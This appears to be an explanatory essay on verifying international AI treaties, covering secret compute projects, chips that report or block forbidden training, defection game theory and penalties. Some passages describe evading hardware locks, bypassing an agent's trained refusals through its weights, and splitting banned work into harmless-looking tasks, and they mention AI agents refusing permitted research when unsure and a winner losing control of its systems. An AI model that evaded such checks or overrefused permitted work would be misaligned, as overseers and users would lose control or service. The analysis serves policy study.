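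A secret project also needs skilled people, and Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers worldwide matter to frontier AI. Governments could interview them and reward informers. The American securities regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, so even a strong right to inspect may do little to shorten the delay.

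### How long a secret project would need

Baker and colleagues cite 2024 data showing that a frontier model tends to take several months to develop, but a state with hidden chips could exceed a treaty limit much sooner. MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and the last column of the table shows a run a hundred times larger. The table's figures are for H100s running at half their peak speed.

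| Hidden H100s | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6.4 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

A site just small enough to avoid detection by satellites could reach the draft's limit in under three days, before inspectors were likely to arrive. That would be a violation, but it wouldn't give the violator a decisive lead, since companies have already released models above the limit. The time others have to respond depends on how much further the violator must go to gain that lead.

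Verification can work by making a violation orders of magnitude harder, which is a more realistic aim than making it impossible. For example, it could make a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. A run that would take three months on 100,000 chips would take 25 years if monitoring left a cheater with only 1,000 chips.

Better algorithms would reduce that protection. If the number of operations needed for a given capability kept falling by about two-thirds each year, the cheater could wait three years and then train for eleven months, finishing in just under four years instead of 25. If limits on research slowed the annual fall to about 42%, the cheater would need at least about six and a half years.

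The time available for a response also depends on the gap between the leading developers when the agreement begins. Suppose an agreement freezes development on both sides, and a lead equal to 24 months of normal progress would be decisive. A violator that started six months ahead would need another 18 months of progress, while one that started six months behind would need 30. (The 24-month lead and the six-month gap are invented.) If secrecy cut the violator's speed to a quarter of normal, the first would need six years and the second ten.

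Nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead would be enough. Military strength may depend more on how many drones and other weapons a country can make, and making them takes time even with better AI. Rivals could also steal the leader's model, because AI companies could not yet protect their models from a well-equipped state.

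These arguments suggest that other states might have years to respond, but automated research could shorten that time. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project could then progress with few human researchers, and so with few of the people most likely to report it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI systems might rapidly improve their successors, but think this would also make the leading state more likely to lose control of its systems.

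### Stopping a project while governments decide

If a secret AI project needed 18 months to gain a decisive lead, a delay like the seven months before the first New START countermeasure would leave time for a response, but one like the six years of the Soviet radar dispute would not. The response would also need time to work, so a chip embargo that began in month 17 would be almost useless.

Baker and colleagues list steps governments could take when the evidence is unclear: asking for an explanation, carrying out a focused investigation, demanding more intrusive checks for a while, or demanding that the suspect temporarily pause a group of chips. The pause is especially useful because it stops a project at that site while governments argue about the evidence. If the accusation proves false, the owner has lost some computing time, which is much easier to repair than the damage from sanctions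 or an air strike.

Members would have to agree to such pauses in advance, or the violator could spend months disputing the request. They could treat a refusal as evidence of a violation, as governments do when a country refuses to cooperate with nuclear inspectors. They would also need to limit the length and number of pauses, because a rival might make false accusations to disrupt a country's commercial AI services. A pause would not affect undiscovered sites.

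### Chips that report and chips that block

Hardware could shorten the delay further. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare two ways of using a secure processor attached to each AI chip.

In a reporting agreement, the processor lets a state prove what its chips are doing but does not restrict what they do. In a blocking agreement, the chips block forbidden work, such as training above a limit without passing safety checks. They apply new rules only if all or most of the members have approved them with a digital signature.

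A state can leave a reporting agreement suddenly, because all its chips are still unrestricted. But the other side's chips are unrestricted too, and it soon sees that the reports have stopped or show forbidden work. It can start training the same day, so the violator's head start is about the detection lag plus the time the other government needs to decide.

A blocking agreement prevents that kind of sudden exit. To leave, a state that cannot disable the locks has to make or buy chips without them, which takes long enough for others to react. The danger is that a state secretly finds a way to disable the locks, perhaps through a software flaw that affects many chips at once. It could then use all its chips while its rivals' chips remained locked, and it could refuse to sign any update that would unlock them.

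Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to show why the length of the head start matters. They give the agreement a value of 1 and losing the race a value of 0. Let U be the value of winning, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and p the chance that the first state to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Neither side gains by defecting if

U(1−d)p < 1.

With U = 1.5 and d = 10%, the agreement is stable only if p is below about 74%. If reports let the other side respond quickly enough to keep p at 55%, defecting is worth about 0.74 and the agreement is stable. If a secret way around the locks raises p to 80%, defecting is worth 1.08, so a state would defect.

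They conclude that reporting would probably be more stable than blocking, unless a state could gain a decisive lead, or do catastrophic damage, within hours of breaking the rules. Blocking would then be better, because the other side could not respond in time. In April 2025 they did not consider this case particularly plausible, but they were assuming that reports would arrive almost in real time.

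The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. If U is 2 instead of 1.5, the limit for p falls from 74% to about 56%, only slightly above the 50% of an even race. Aarne and Petrie suggest that U could be anywhere from 2 to 10 for a state that valued each additional gain in territory and resources equally. With U = 3 and d = 10%, the limit is 37%, so the state would defect even if its rival responded immediately and each had an equal chance of winning.

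States could combine the two designs by having chips report their work and also require a licence that members regularly renewed. If a government claimed to have lost some of its chips, the other members could refuse to renew those chips' licences, and the chips would stop working wherever they were. This penalty would be fast and would not require the violator's consent. It would also give whoever controlled the licences power over other countries' computing, so Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through hardware.

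Both designs require states to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that international inspectors take apart one device in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one of them, assuming that examination always revealed tampering. Rivals could also each build a security processor and have both processors control every chip, so that neither rival had to rely on the other's design.

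### AI agents that refuse to break treaties

If AI agents do most of the research, a government that wants to break an agreement will need them to do the work. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest designing AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate international agreements. Chayes and Chayes similarly argued that officials' sense of legal duty makes outright violations harder.

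Such agents would let a government commit itself in advance. If it later changed its mind, it would have to retrain the agents, replace them or use human researchers, and the delay could give others time to respond.

Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for today's systems after a few years of research and substantial effort, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. MIRI notes that companies already train models to follow written specifications, but that this training is far from reliable. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also bypass the training. A government could demand the weights from its own companies, so training alone would not stop it.

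Chips that run only approved models, one of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue, could make the restriction harder to remove. Rivals could then use the chips' reports to check that a data centre was running the agreed version. But hidden chips and secret ways around the chips' locks would again be a problem.

The agents would also have to recognise a violation. A government could divide a banned project into small tasks that look harmless, or it could give a false reason for the work, as the Soviet Union did for its radar at Krasnoyarsk. If the agents refused whenever they were unsure, they would disrupt much permitted research.

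### How much a heavy penalty would help

If verification works only half the time, a heavier penalty can make up for some of its failures. In the earlier condition for a patient state, the threat of retaliation deters cheating if

w(W−R) ≤ (1−w)q(R−P).

As before, w is the chance of gaining a decisive lead worth W, and q is the chance of detection. With W = 10, q = 0.5, R = 3 and P = 1, w can be at most 12.5%.

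Now suppose the others impose a lasting penalty that reduces P to −5. The condition becomes 7w ≤ 4(1−w), so w can be as high as 4/11, or about 36%. The penalty nearly triples the highest risk at which the agreement holds, even if detection does not improve.

The benefit shrinks if the violator doubts that the others will act. The table assumes that the others stop cooperating even if they don't impose the penalty.

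| Chance that the others impose the penalty | Highest tolerable chance of a decisive lead |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 100% | 36% |

The penalty also has to last. For a state with δ = 0.9, a permanent penalty raises the limit from 9.7% to about 34%, but a five-period penalty raises it only to about 22%. A violator has reason to expect the shorter penalty, given the record of sanctions coalitions. If the lead were worth 100 instead of 10, even a permanent penalty would raise a patient state's limit only from 1% to about 4%.

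Delay weakens the threat of a penalty by giving the violator more time to succeed first. Suppose that a secret project has a 20% chance of gaining a decisive lead in each half-year. If the penalty takes effect after one year, the project has a 36% chance of succeeding first, which is just low enough for the threat to deter. If it takes effect after 18 months, the chance is 49%, and the threat no longer deters. A government might therefore gain as much by acting six months sooner as by finding a much harsher penalty.

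### Whether winning is worth anything

The analysis so far assumes that the violator wants to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field, is in nobody's interest, because the winner might lose control of its systems or a rival might start a war to prevent its victory. A state that believed this would have no reason to cheat. In the decisive-lead condition, W would be no higher than R, and a patient state would comply even if there were no penalty for cheating.

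Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs that supporters of a race assume, then change them in steps. They stress that only the order of the payoffs matters. The numbers in the table are the payoffs to one state.

| What the two states do | View of those who favour racing | After the authors' arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
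| Only the other races | 0 | 0 |

The first set of payoffs is a Prisoners' Dilemma, and the second is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. In a stag hunt, each state does best to hold back if the other does. Each would race only because it feared that the other would, so each most needs assurance, meaning good evidence that the other is complying.

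With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. The threshold rises as the benefits of cooperation shrink. If the payoff when neither races were 3.2 instead of 5, the order of the payoffs would be the same, but the state would need to be about 83% sure that its rival will hold back. So even in a stag hunt, weak verification can lead to a race that neither side wants.

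Besides the danger of losing control, the argument relies on two other assumptions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead may not be decisive, which makes a state indifferent between racing alone and joint restraint. They then raise the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks. Someone who doubted that cooperation would reduce the risks could accept their other arguments and still see no clear reason to prefer an agreement.

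The main reply is that states disagree about the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hope for cooperation only if the leading countries come to understand the dangers of a race. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers that Aarne and Petrie cite, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. In Aarne and Petrie's model, if winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% would defect if it had more than a 53% chance of winning. A government that puts it at 33% would defect only if its chance of winning were above about 75%.

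One sceptical government can start a race. If it has the first set of payoffs, it will race whatever its rival does. A rival with the second set would rather hold back, but once it expects the sceptic to race, it will race too, because racing then gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Neither government can see directly what the other believes, and one that wanted to race would have reason to claim it was afraid.

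Punishment can give the sceptic a reason to hold back even if it doesn't change its mind about the danger. Suppose other states imposed a penalty of 1.5 on a state that raced alone. The sceptic's payoff from racing alone would fall from 4 to 2.5, below the 3 it gets if neither races. It would then be in a stag hunt as well, but would hold back only if at least 80% sure that its rival would too. A penalty of 3 would lower that threshold to 50%. Each state therefore needs less certainty that the other is complying when violators can be punished more reliably.
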